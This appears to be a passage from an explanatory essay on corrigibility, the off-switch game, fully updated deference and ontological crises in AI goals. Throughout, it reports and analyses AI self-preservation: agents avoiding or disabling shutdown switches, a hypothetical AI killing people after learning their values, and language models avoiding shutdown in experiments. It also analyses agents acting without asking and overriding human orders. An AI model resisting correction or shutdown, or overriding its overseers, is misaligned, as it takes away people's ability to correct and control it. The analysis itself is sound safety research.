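Assuming a fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, since people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model an owner who allows the act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the act's value to her and a larger β means she is less reliable. With β = 2, she would wrongly stop the +10 act less than 1% of the time, and the robot that is 99% sure would defer. With β = 5, she would stop it 12% of the time, and the robot would act.

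Designers could make the robot defer more by keeping it less certain than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that these conditions undermine any guarantee that an AI will always defer. In his example, an assistant thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant books without asking. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves, so Neth thinks a capable AI would have to allow for misleading answers.

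Neth accepts that it is reasonable for an AI to overrule people who are probably mistaken if its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, is reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right values. If deference depends on the prior, they have to write down the right probabilities instead, which may be just as hard. The AI also can't simply observe how often people err. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that behaviour alone doesn't separate what people want from how rationally they pursue it. An AI that sees someone press the switch can conclude either that it was wrong about her values or that she is irrational.

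Neth also questions whether the AI would want to learn at all. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent's expected result worse, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. Exact updating takes more computation than any realistic machine can do, so a sensible AI will allow for failures. Suppose that the robot in the table is 99% sure and its owner never errs, but it expects to mistake her answer for its opposite 3% of the time. Asking is then worth 9.6 and acting without asking is worth 9.7, so the robot doesn't ask.

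### When the AI knows things that people don't

The owner in the original game knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a perfectly rational user wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

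| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user can judge only by her version. She refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Telling the user more can make the AI ask less. In a variant with three versions, the AI asks about both kinds of code when she knows only the first digit of her version number, but about just one kind when she knows the whole number.

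The AI doesn't betray the user by failing to ask here, since it shares her goal and she ends up better off. If it could tell her everything it had observed, it could always defer to her without loss. But an AI that knew far more than its users could seldom tell them everything, and they would find it hard to distinguish this helpful independence from a harmful kind. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this type never keeps running when a watchful person would have switched it off, but only under several conditions, including that people never request a needless shutdown and that the agent knows what they have observed.

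### Learning first and acting afterwards

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the owner's wishes only by giving her the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

The first row of the table shows why. If the owner errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. If the robot could instead disable the switch and study her until it knew for certain whether the act was good, it would act only when the act was good, which is worth 6. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to study her, but not to leave her in control.

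Yudkowsky's name for this is the problem of fully updated deference. The Arbital entry *updated deference* develops the argument roughly as follows:

1. An AI is unsure which of several utility functions is right, and believes that people's behaviour is evidence about this.
2. When people try to switch it off, it infers that its current guess is wrong.
3. It may therefore prefer being off to acting on a guess, because people would then pursue the right function themselves.
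4. But it would do better still to stay on, learn the right function from people, and pursue it more effectively than they can.
5. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer.
6. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

An AI that is still uncertain about its goal, but expects no more evidence about it, will act as if the goal were fixed. For example, if it gives one utility function a probability of 60% and another 40%, it will maximise their weighted average, just as it would if its designers had specified that average as its goal.

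This would do no harm if the AI was going to learn what people really value. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It really is uncertain about what people want, but only about the colour. It makes blue paperclips, and its programmers try to switch it off. They argue that if it lets them switch it off, they will at least fill the universe with things in the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

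*Updated deference* considers some ways to make an AI that is uncertain about value accept correction. Designers could make the AI believe that it can't learn the right utility function by watching people, but then it would also learn nothing from an attempt to switch it off. They could make it believe that people act in ways that are fairly good under every utility function it hasn't ruled out, but a more capable AI could probably find a better compromise. To accept correction, the AI would have to believe that its own reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after taking that belief into account, and nobody knows how to build such a belief.

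### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, who helped design the off-switch game, answered the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that the 2022 article reports. He pointed out that staying on to observe people is itself an act that might be harmful, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line. The original proof applies to this act too, so the AI should propose it and let people decide. He also thought that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. An AI whose prior led it to a goal only 0.1% worse than the true one would probably still serve people far better than their own efforts.

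Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any rule for learning values that anyone could currently write to leave the AI with values far from people's own. A good enough rule would produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge, but the AI still wouldn't let them change the rule.

Russell's point about observing is correct if people's decisions follow the value that the AI is trying to learn. The paperclip AI's programmers would stop it whatever colour it chose, so their decisions don't follow that value. To the AI, they are unreliable judges of paperclip colours, like an owner with a high e. The article concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

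Russell also argued that the approach was progress, even if unfinished. He thought writing down a method for learning values was far easier than writing down the values themselves, just as writing down a method for finding square roots is far easier than writing down the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted this as progress towards an AI with the right goal, but not towards one that people could switch off if the method was wrong.

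### A programming error in what the agent learns

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown how an ordinary programming mistake could have this effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the owner knows which. The risky act is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program and calculates the risky act's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

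The faulty robot calculates that the risky act is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so by its figures no sensible owner would want to stop it. Carey assumes that the robots allow for occasional human slips, so the faulty one can dismiss an order to shut down as a slip. The loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the owner can expect to lose overall, whatever orders she gives.

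Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order raises the average to 0.9. The owner orders the safe act and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch works if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes even a robot that works properly shut itself down. Setting the reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have received is fragile, because even the smallest benefit from avoiding the switch would then make the robot avoid it.

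Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a test for whether a robot's model is faulty. The robot follows orders for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts them badly, the robot defers from then on. Carey replied that a robot that recorded a good act and a bad one as the same act would pass the test perfectly and then do the bad one. He concluded that designers should want a small shutdown module that has code they can verify and works even if they got the rest of the system wrong.

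### What later work changes

Some recent work strengthens the case for deference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the next block must go at the side, while for shape B it can go at the side or on top. The robot starts with a 25% probability for A. The person wants A and puts a block at the side, but this raises the probability of A to only 40%, because someone building B would do the same half of the time. The robot therefore builds B. If its prior for B is above two thirds, no placement of the next block can stop it.

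The robot does better if it assumes she chose her move to be understood. Someone who wanted B could have made this obvious by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning overcomes the prior in games where a single move can distinguish the goals. This partly answers Neth's concern about bad priors, but it wouldn't help with a shape the robot had never considered.

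*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an urgent request to shut down is credible evidence of a possible catastrophe, so an agent that generally prefers to keep running might prefer to stop once people ask. Suppose the robot is 99% sure the act is good, but the bad outcome is worth −10,000 instead of −20. Acting is now worth −90.1, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 109.9e, where e is the owner's error rate. The robot therefore defers if the owner errs less than 9% of the time and otherwise shuts itself down, so it never bypasses the switch. This is a strong reply for any agent that recognises a catastrophe as one, but the paperclip AI would not count people's deaths as a loss.

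Tests on language models suggest that the wording of a request matters too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which models working through maths problems learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. In another test, three leading models stopped resisting once researchers explained how to comply. Neither test involved a catastrophe or measured whether the models were uncertain about people's values.

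Other authors question whether people have a utility function to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how incomplete preferences could weaken a robot's deference. Someone forced to choose between two things she can't compare may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will take this for irrationality and have less reason to defer to her. They also prove that if people are imperfectly rational, a robot must represent its uncertainty about their values to remain under their supervision, though the proof doesn't show that this uncertainty is sufficient.

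Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown order absolute priority over the robot's task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also looks for a method that doesn't depend on value learning, because the off-switch result assumes an AI that already tries to maximise human utility. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi ranks an agent's goals in this order: waiting for a person's decision, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding drastic effects, and finally doing its task. The weights on these goals are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait, so in the one-step game the agent waits however sure it is and however often people err.

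Nayebi's agent reliably waits, even when acting has a higher expected value. If the owner in the table is wrong half of the time and the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, waiting has an expected value of 4.85 and acting 9.7. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and relies on watchful people to prevent this.

In 2001, Yudkowsky rejected giving an AI a separate goal of accepting correction because he expected the AI to satisfy that goal in ways its programmers would hate. Nayebi's design partly avoids this problem by rewarding the agent for waiting, whether or not the person then approves. The agent still has a reason to persuade people to let it do its task, so Nayebi ranks truthfulness above the task. But a message counts as truthful if every sentence in it is true, so the agent could still leave out whatever might make people refuse.

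## When a new picture of the world changes what a goal means

An agent that doesn't know whether the writer of a letter is asking for wells or schools can count both. But an agent may also discover that the world doesn't contain the things it was built to count. In an example from LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them build an AI to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. In the AI's model of the world, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Its utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others.

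The AI then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, so the utility function has nothing to count. A person would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on making diamonds. The AI can't do this unless its program includes a way to find the old objects in the new model.

The kinds of things in an agent's model of the world make up its ontology. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the diamond AI's situation an ontological crisis. It differs from a change of goal, such as the one Gandhi's pill would cause, because the utility function is still as the programmers wrote it. It also differs from doubt about a goal, because the AI may be certain that its function is right and still be unable to apply it. The agent with the envelope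 is unsure which of several functions is right, but it can use any of them to score whatever happens.

Goal preservation doesn't help either, because the diamond AI's present goal gives every result in the nuclear world the same score.

How an AI responds to a new model of the world depends on details of its program. In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics. The robot then crashes because its utility function wasn't written for this kind of input.

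A program that keeps running may base its choices on a world it thinks is very unlikely. Suppose the diamond AI's function gives zero to any world without basic carbon atoms. The AI is 99.9% sure of nuclear physics, but it gives a 0.1% chance to a world where atoms are basic and a giant computer made of them feeds the AI's sensors a simulation of nuclear physics. Plan A would make a thousand tonnes of diamond in the nuclear world and none in the other. Plan B would make none in the nuclear world and one gram in the other. By the AI's function, plan A is worth 0 and plan B is worth 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so the AI chooses plan B.

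A crisis like this could happen without any new physics. According to LessWrong, an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its own model long before it discovered anything new about matter. A utility function written for the old representation would then fail in the same way.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposed a method for carrying a utility function over from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁. Each model has a finite list of states that the world might be in. It gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both models, but its utility function, U, covers only the states of O₀. The method works like this:

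1. Construct a map, φ, that matches each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each match. Construct a second map from the old states back to the new ones.
2. Choose the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other. To test this, translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The same test applies in the other direction, and matching states should produce similar sensor readings.
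3. Give each new state, *s*, the average utility of the old states, *o*, that match it: U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o).

To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map the computer found and the resulting utilities. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in old cell 3.

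| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder because the correct cell depends on why the programmer chose old cell 3, which was one step from the right end and two steps from the left. If the programmer chose it because it was next to the right-hand door, the agent should go to new cell 4. If the programmer wanted the agent two steps in from the left-hand door, it should go to new cell 3. The method picks new cell 4 in both cases because it compares the structure of the two models and has no information about the programmer's reason.

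De Blanc wanted the match between old and new states not to depend on their names, but structure alone may not be enough to decide it. Suppose an agent wants a coin under a cup to show heads. It can turn the coin over but can never see it. Its new model also has two states, and turning the coin over switches between them. Matching the first state to either heads or tails passes every test perfectly, so the agent could end up working for tails after it changes models.

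Even in the corridor example, the computer settled on several different maps depending on its random starting values, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. He called the method "ad-hoc", noted that it would take too much computation for large models, and hoped others would find better methods.

### Goals that physics might leave undefined

De Blanc expected the two models to be similar, since both describe the same reality. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) considers what happens if nothing in the new model resembles what the goal was about. In its example, programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI first encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that souls don't exist.

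Tegmark thinks this could happen to almost any goal we might want to give an AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI has reason to improve its model of the world, because a better model helps it achieve its goal.
2. The better model may reveal that the goal is undefined. This could happen to "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" as well as to the goal about souls.
3. A truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But physics may not have a well-defined end of time, and an arrangement that the AI achieved earlier usually wouldn't last.
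4. Words such as "good" and "happy" exist because of human evolution, so they may have no exact meaning for most arrangements of particles, which contain no stars, planets or people.
5. The only goals we can now program that are guaranteed to stay well defined are therefore about physical quantities, such as energy or entropy.
6. We have no reason to think that any of these goals would be good for people.

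An AI that maximised entropy, for instance, would leave a uniform universe in which nothing changes. One that maximised the amount of consciousness would favour ten billion people in unbearable pain over nine billion happy ones. Tegmark also doubts that human beings are the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI given such a problem as its goal could probably do better by eliminating us.

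The third step requires more than most goals need. Someone who wants a warm house has a clear enough goal if they can compare the outcomes they could bring about, without ranking every possible universe. This is less reassuring for a very powerful AI, which could bring about outcomes that nobody has ever had to judge. The fifth step may be too optimistic. According to LessWrong, people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and a later theory might replace the quantities that now look fundamental.

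### What counts as a paperclip

Some goals are unclear even if the agent's picture of physics never changes. Petersen asks what an AI that maximises paperclips should count as a paperclip. Do staples or C-clamps count? What about clips so flimsy that they would snap in use, clips in a simulated world, or clips only 20 nanometres long, which are too small to hold anything we would call paper?

The AI's plans depend heavily on the answers. A gram of steel makes about one ordinary paperclip three centimetres long. The same gram would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ clips of the same shape 20 nanometres long, because each is 1.5 million times smaller in every dimension. If these tiny clips count as paperclips, the AI has almost no reason to make larger ones.

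Petersen also asks whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more paperclips. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, the AI has to leave some paper and people alone, which makes it much less dangerous. Showing the AI a sample and telling it to make "things like this" doesn't specify which features matter, and the sample's features include its history and the dust on its surface.

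New knowledge can raise more questions of this kind. Once the diamond AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. LessWrong compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can know exactly which parts of a chimpanzee's brain resemble ours and still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee. A rule for translating the old goal will have to settle such cases, even if its programmers never thought about them.

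Petersen concedes that designers might avoid his questions by specifying the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip precisely. An AI that set out to maximise the number of those objects could still be a serious danger.

### Whether the agent is choosing its own goal

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that even this kind of precision wouldn't make a goal's meaning permanent. Technical terms are defined using other technical terms, and all of them depend on scientific theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If the theories turn out to be wrong, the agent has to reinterpret the goal or give it up as meaningless.

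Totschnig asks what we would do with an old instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If we read the instruction as its writers understood it, nobody can carry it out. We could instead work out what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Lawyers have long had a similar dispute about how to read constitutions.

He concludes that an AI that learns about the world will in practice decide for itself what its goal is. Its goal depends on how it understands the world, and we can't predict what understanding it will reach, since even human beings have produced very different worldviews. He calls this full autonomy, by which he means deciding one's own goals as well as how to achieve them. (He also argues that such an AI would judge whether its goal was valid, which is a separate claim.)

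Defenders of goal preservation can reply that the goal stays the same in name, since an AI told to maximise paperclips is still trying to maximise paperclips. They hope that this will give designers some control if they word the goal carefully. Totschnig answers that designers can't have much control over an AI if they can't foresee how it will interpret the words.

This answer works against the designers' hopes, but it doesn't show that the AI chooses its goal. Someone who promises to pay a restaurant bill before seeing it may be surprised by the total but doesn't choose it. Likewise, if an AI follows a fixed rule such as de Blanc's, and the rule gives a single result, the two models determine the new goal, however surprising it is. The coin under the cup is different because the rule allows two answers, so whether the result is heads or tails depends on something else, such as the random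 values from which the computer starts its search. Even then, the AI doesn't really seem to be choosing.

### Carrying the value over

One proposal is that the agent should keep valuing whatever its old concept turns out to refer to. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value heat for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends concluding that the moving particles are the heat, just as a set of woven threads is a sock, instead of despairing that the universe contains no heat. More generally, if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes over X's value.

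The nearest surviving concept can be the wrong one. Suppose these people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that caloric made heat good. When they learn that there is no caloric, the closest thing to it might be electricity. Arbital suggests that they should go back to the liking for warmth they had before they adopted the theory, and attach it to the motion of particles. Someone who thought that "right" meant "commanded by God" and then lost their faith could similarly return to their earlier moral feelings instead of looking for the most godlike thing left.

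An AI programmed only to maximise caloric has no earlier feeling to go back to. It would do better with external reference semantics, because it could treat "caloric" as its programmers' mistaken description of something and ask them what they meant. But it may have the same trouble identifying the programmers. In an example from LessWrong, an AI expects programmers to be made of carbon atoms and finds only quantum fields.

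A desire for consistency won't make an agent rescue its old values either. In Arbital's example, someone who values moving particles as heat is consistent, but so is someone who has stopped caring about heat, and neither has a reason to become like the other. Arbital presents its advice as an appeal to people who are still confused and feel drawn to both options. An AI's designers would have to build in the preference for rescuing old values.

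Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have proved when a concept is guaranteed to survive a change of theory. They consider two parts of the world and a concept that meets two conditions:

- Once someone knows the value of the concept, neither part gives them any further information about the other.
- Either part is enough on its own to work out the value of the concept.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one portion by studying their exact motions in a distant one.

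If a new theory makes the same predictions about both portions and fully explains the connection between them, any information the portions share must appear in the new theory's own terms. Both portions carry the temperature, so the new terms must be enough to calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds for every concept that meets the two conditions, and that meeting only the first does not guarantee it. Both results hold approximately if the conditions are nearly true.

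This is the most solid result in the area, but it helps with some goals more than others. An agent that wants to keep a gas at 20 degrees can expect the concept of temperature to survive in its new picture of the world. The theorem doesn't help Tegmark's AI, whose goal concerns souls, because nobody can work out anything about souls by examining parts of the world. The theorem also shows only that the old concept can be calculated from the new ones. The agent still has to find out how, and its program has to make it keep valuing the result.

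### The same problem in people

De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai doubts that people have a general method for doing this. In everyday life, we divide the world into ourselves, other people and "dumb matter", and our values apply to those categories. We treat pain as a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. Even selfishness depends on this division. A person can be selfish by favoring whatever they think of as "me", but an AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of which particles it was.

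The usual example of a human ontological crisis, also given in LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, is a believer's loss of faith. Wei Dai thinks this is a mild case at most, because a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from the same world without the gods, while both are very different from a world of particles.

He thinks we manage because we never really replace our everyday model of the world. We keep it, along with our values, and use physics only when we need a better prediction. We can therefore learn that everything consists of particles without deciding which patterns of particles are pain. One commenter on his post said they still ate apples after learning that apples are made of atoms.

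Wei Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no principled way to translate our values exists, and that some nihilism would then be justified. Another commenter thought the problem was more likely to have too many solutions than none. Many goals would have led the robot that collects change to pick up the same coins in its owner's house, and it could adopt any of them. If the commenter is right, people are like the agent with the coin under the cup, and have to choose among the solutions using something other than the values they started with.

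Wei Dai expects our present approach to fail if people can one day copy or merge their minds. Someone who believes everyone's views should count equally knows how to run a vote in a town of 100 people. But if one resident makes 150 copies of himself the night before the vote, whoever runs it has to decide whether the copies get 150 votes or share one.

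## Whether a final goal can be learned or corrected by reasoning

An agent in an ontological crisis has to change its goal because the old one no longer makes sense. People also give up goals that still make sense. At the end of Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge understands money as well as before, but he now cares more about good cheer and company. Most readers think his values have changed and that he is better for it. Petersen discusses Scrooge because it is hard to explain how anyone could improve a final goal by learning.

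### Hume's dilemma

Instrumental goals are fairly easy to learn. A paperclip maker can try mining ore, see whether this gets it more steel, and stop if it doesn't. Its further goal tells it whether mining was worth pursuing. A final goal has no further goal behind it, which leads to a dilemma:

1. If an agent changes its final goal, it either has a reason for the change or has none.
2. If it has a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some standard that the agent already accepted.
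3. In that case, the agent was really pursuing that standard all along, and the old goal wasn't final.
4. If it has no reason, the change was arbitrary and the agent didn't learn anything.
5. So an agent can't learn a final goal.

Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. It supports David Hume's thesis that beliefs, even beliefs about ethics, can't change a person's goals unless the person already has another goal, such as being ethical. The dilemma matters for AI because human values are too complex to write out in full. If designers can't program a goal that complex and an AI can't learn it, the AI apparently can't have it.

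One could say that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and learned that money was a poor means to happiness. Petersen thinks this explains little because happiness is such a vague goal. Scrooge may have found a better means to happiness, or he may have learned what happiness is, and there is no sharp line between the two.

### Filling in a vague goal

Specificationism holds that some practical reasoning consists of making vague ends more definite. Petersen uses it to answer the dilemma. He thinks an agent can judge different ways of filling in its goal by how well they fit with everything else it believes and wants. This standard of coherence has enough content to guide reasoning, but he considers it too formal to count as a goal itself. Similarly, someone who notices that two of their beliefs contradict each other can give one up without first adopting the goal of being consistent.

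A goal that both required and prohibited paperclips under 20 nanometres long would be incoherent, so an agent with that goal would have to resolve the contradiction. If the agent believes that a material called phlebotinum doesn't exist, it can't coherently aim to make paperclips out of it. Its goals also affect its beliefs by giving it reasons to learn. If stronger, lighter clips might serve its purpose better, it has a reason to study materials science.

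Philosophers disagree about what coherence is. In Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt's account, some thoughts support one another and others conflict, and each of these links has a weight. The agent chooses which thoughts to accept so that the links it respects have the greatest total weight. It respects a conflict by accepting one of the two thoughts and rejecting the other.

Suppose a traveller wants "a good holiday". Tiredness supports going somewhere quiet, with a weight of 4, and happy memories support going to the beach, with a weight of 2. Beaches are crowded in August, so the two options conflict, with a weight of 3.

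| The traveller accepts | Support respected | Conflict respected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet only | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Beach only | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The traveller now looks for somewhere quiet, which is a more definite goal. But if the 4 and the 2 were swapped, the same method would choose the beach. A follower of Hume can therefore say that the weights are the traveller's actual final goals. The specificationist can reply that the traveller could revise any of the weights, for instance on learning that the tiredness comes from an illness. That is true, but each revision would depend on the other weights.

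### Whether value learners do this

Petersen thinks that Dewey's value learners, which maximise a utility function they don't know at first, already reason in this way. Such an agent uses its beliefs to work out its goal and its goal to decide what to find out next. He also suggests that an AI trained by reward might find many separate reward signals harder to manipulate than one, and that balancing them would be a problem like the traveller's.

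But a value learner doesn't really escape the dilemma. When the agent in Bostrom's story opens the envelope and starts building wells, its final goal is still to do what the letter asks, and it has only found out what that is. Its designers also gave it a test for which utility function is right, and nothing it learns will make it doubt that test. It can learn what to do because the goal behind its learning stays fixed. This may be all its designers need, but it doesn't help them if they chose the wrong test.

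Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, still lists the dilemma first among three philosophical problems facing this approach.

### Hortense and her Tuesdays

Petersen wants coherence to make a machine's goal more definite and also to lead the machine towards ethics. He starts with coherence over time, using an example from Parfit. A man cares equally about pleasure and pain in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs, and he agrees that he will be the one who suffers.

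Parfit thought the case showed that some final goals are irrational. If so, sacrificing every conscious being for paperclips might be irrational too, and perhaps a superintelligence wouldn't do it. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at choosing means to his ends, which is all Bostrom assumes about a superintelligence.

The philosopher Sharon Street imagines such a life for a woman she calls Hortense. To save a little money, Hortense books surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. But she knows that when Tuesday comes, she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot.

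Suppose the anaesthetic costs $50 and the thugs charge $20. On Monday, Hortense doesn't care about the pain, so she prefers the thugs because they are cheaper. On Tuesday, she would give $10,000 to avoid the pain, so she pays them to leave. If she foresees this on Monday, and thugs who won't take bribes charge $200, her cheapest workable plan is to buy the anaesthetic, as anyone else would. Street also mentions this solution.

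Petersen argues that Hortense's final goal in effect changes twice a week. Bostrom holds that agents have an instrumental reason to prevent such changes, so by his standard Hortense not only has odd final goals but also chooses means badly. Petersen adds that her plans are so incoherent that she hardly seems to be one person.

However, Hortense could remove the conflict and keep the strange preference. If she could rewrite her own mind on Monday, she would make herself indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while it was happening. This would save her $50 without giving up anything she cares about on Monday. She would then have a coherent plan, and would go on scheduling painful operations for Tuesdays.

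Street also describes Indy, for whom this works. He still feels pain on Tuesdays, but with the detachment of a Buddhist monk. Petersen accepts that Indy is coherent, because he avoids distress every day and pain doesn't distress him on Tuesdays. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that this makes Indy a poor test, since pain on Tuesdays is a different experience for him.

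Chappell therefore offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, he will first be brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the suffering. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

Someone who consistently chose to suffer on Tuesday could have the same preferences every day of the week, so their present and future preferences wouldn't conflict. If that person is irrational, it isn't because they are incoherent. Parfit would say that reason requires more than coherence, while Street would say that the preference is merely eccentric. On either view, a goal can be coherent over time and still be terrible.

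### From future selves to other people

Petersen doesn't rely on coherence over time alone. He adds some beliefs about personal identity that he expects any superintelligence to have:

1. A complex final goal is too vague to program in full, so an AI has to learn it by looking for coherence.
2. Coherence includes consistency with its future goals, because a plan needs the cooperation of later selves.
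3. Software can split and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate descendant that pursues the same goal.
4. The connection also runs backwards. The AI directs its successors towards its goals, just as its predecessors directed it towards theirs. Its predecessors include its human designers, so their goals help to determine its own.
5. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's goals either.
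6. The AI therefore has to look for coherence among everyone's goals, and this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

At the fourth step, a paperclip maker would work out why people want paperclips and conclude that it should make useful ones. The fifth step is meant to deal with designers who have bad goals. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who builds an AI to turn everything and everyone into paperclips, as revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. The AI would see that the scientist's goals are connected to other people's goals and take those into account too.

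Parfit and Thomas Nagel had already tried to extend people's concern for their own future into concern for others. The usual objection is that someone who makes a sacrifice for their future self benefits later, whereas someone who makes one for a stranger doesn't. This objection is weaker for software that can copy itself, because there may be no fact about which copy is the original agent.

This is a good argument against selfishness, but a paperclip maker isn't selfish. It never cared which machine made the paperclips, so it has nothing to reconsider when it learns that the line between itself and its copies is blurred. It can still get more paperclips by helping a copy, whereas helping a gardener would produce gardens instead.

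The fourth step is the weakest, and Petersen describes it as his own addition. An agent has a reason to influence what its successors want, because they will affect whether it achieves its goal, but it has no similar reason to adopt what its predecessors wanted. An agent whose goal of making paperclips came from a typing error can know exactly what its designers intended and still keep making paperclips. Similarly, people can learn that natural selection gave them their desires because those desires led to more descendants, and still use contraception.

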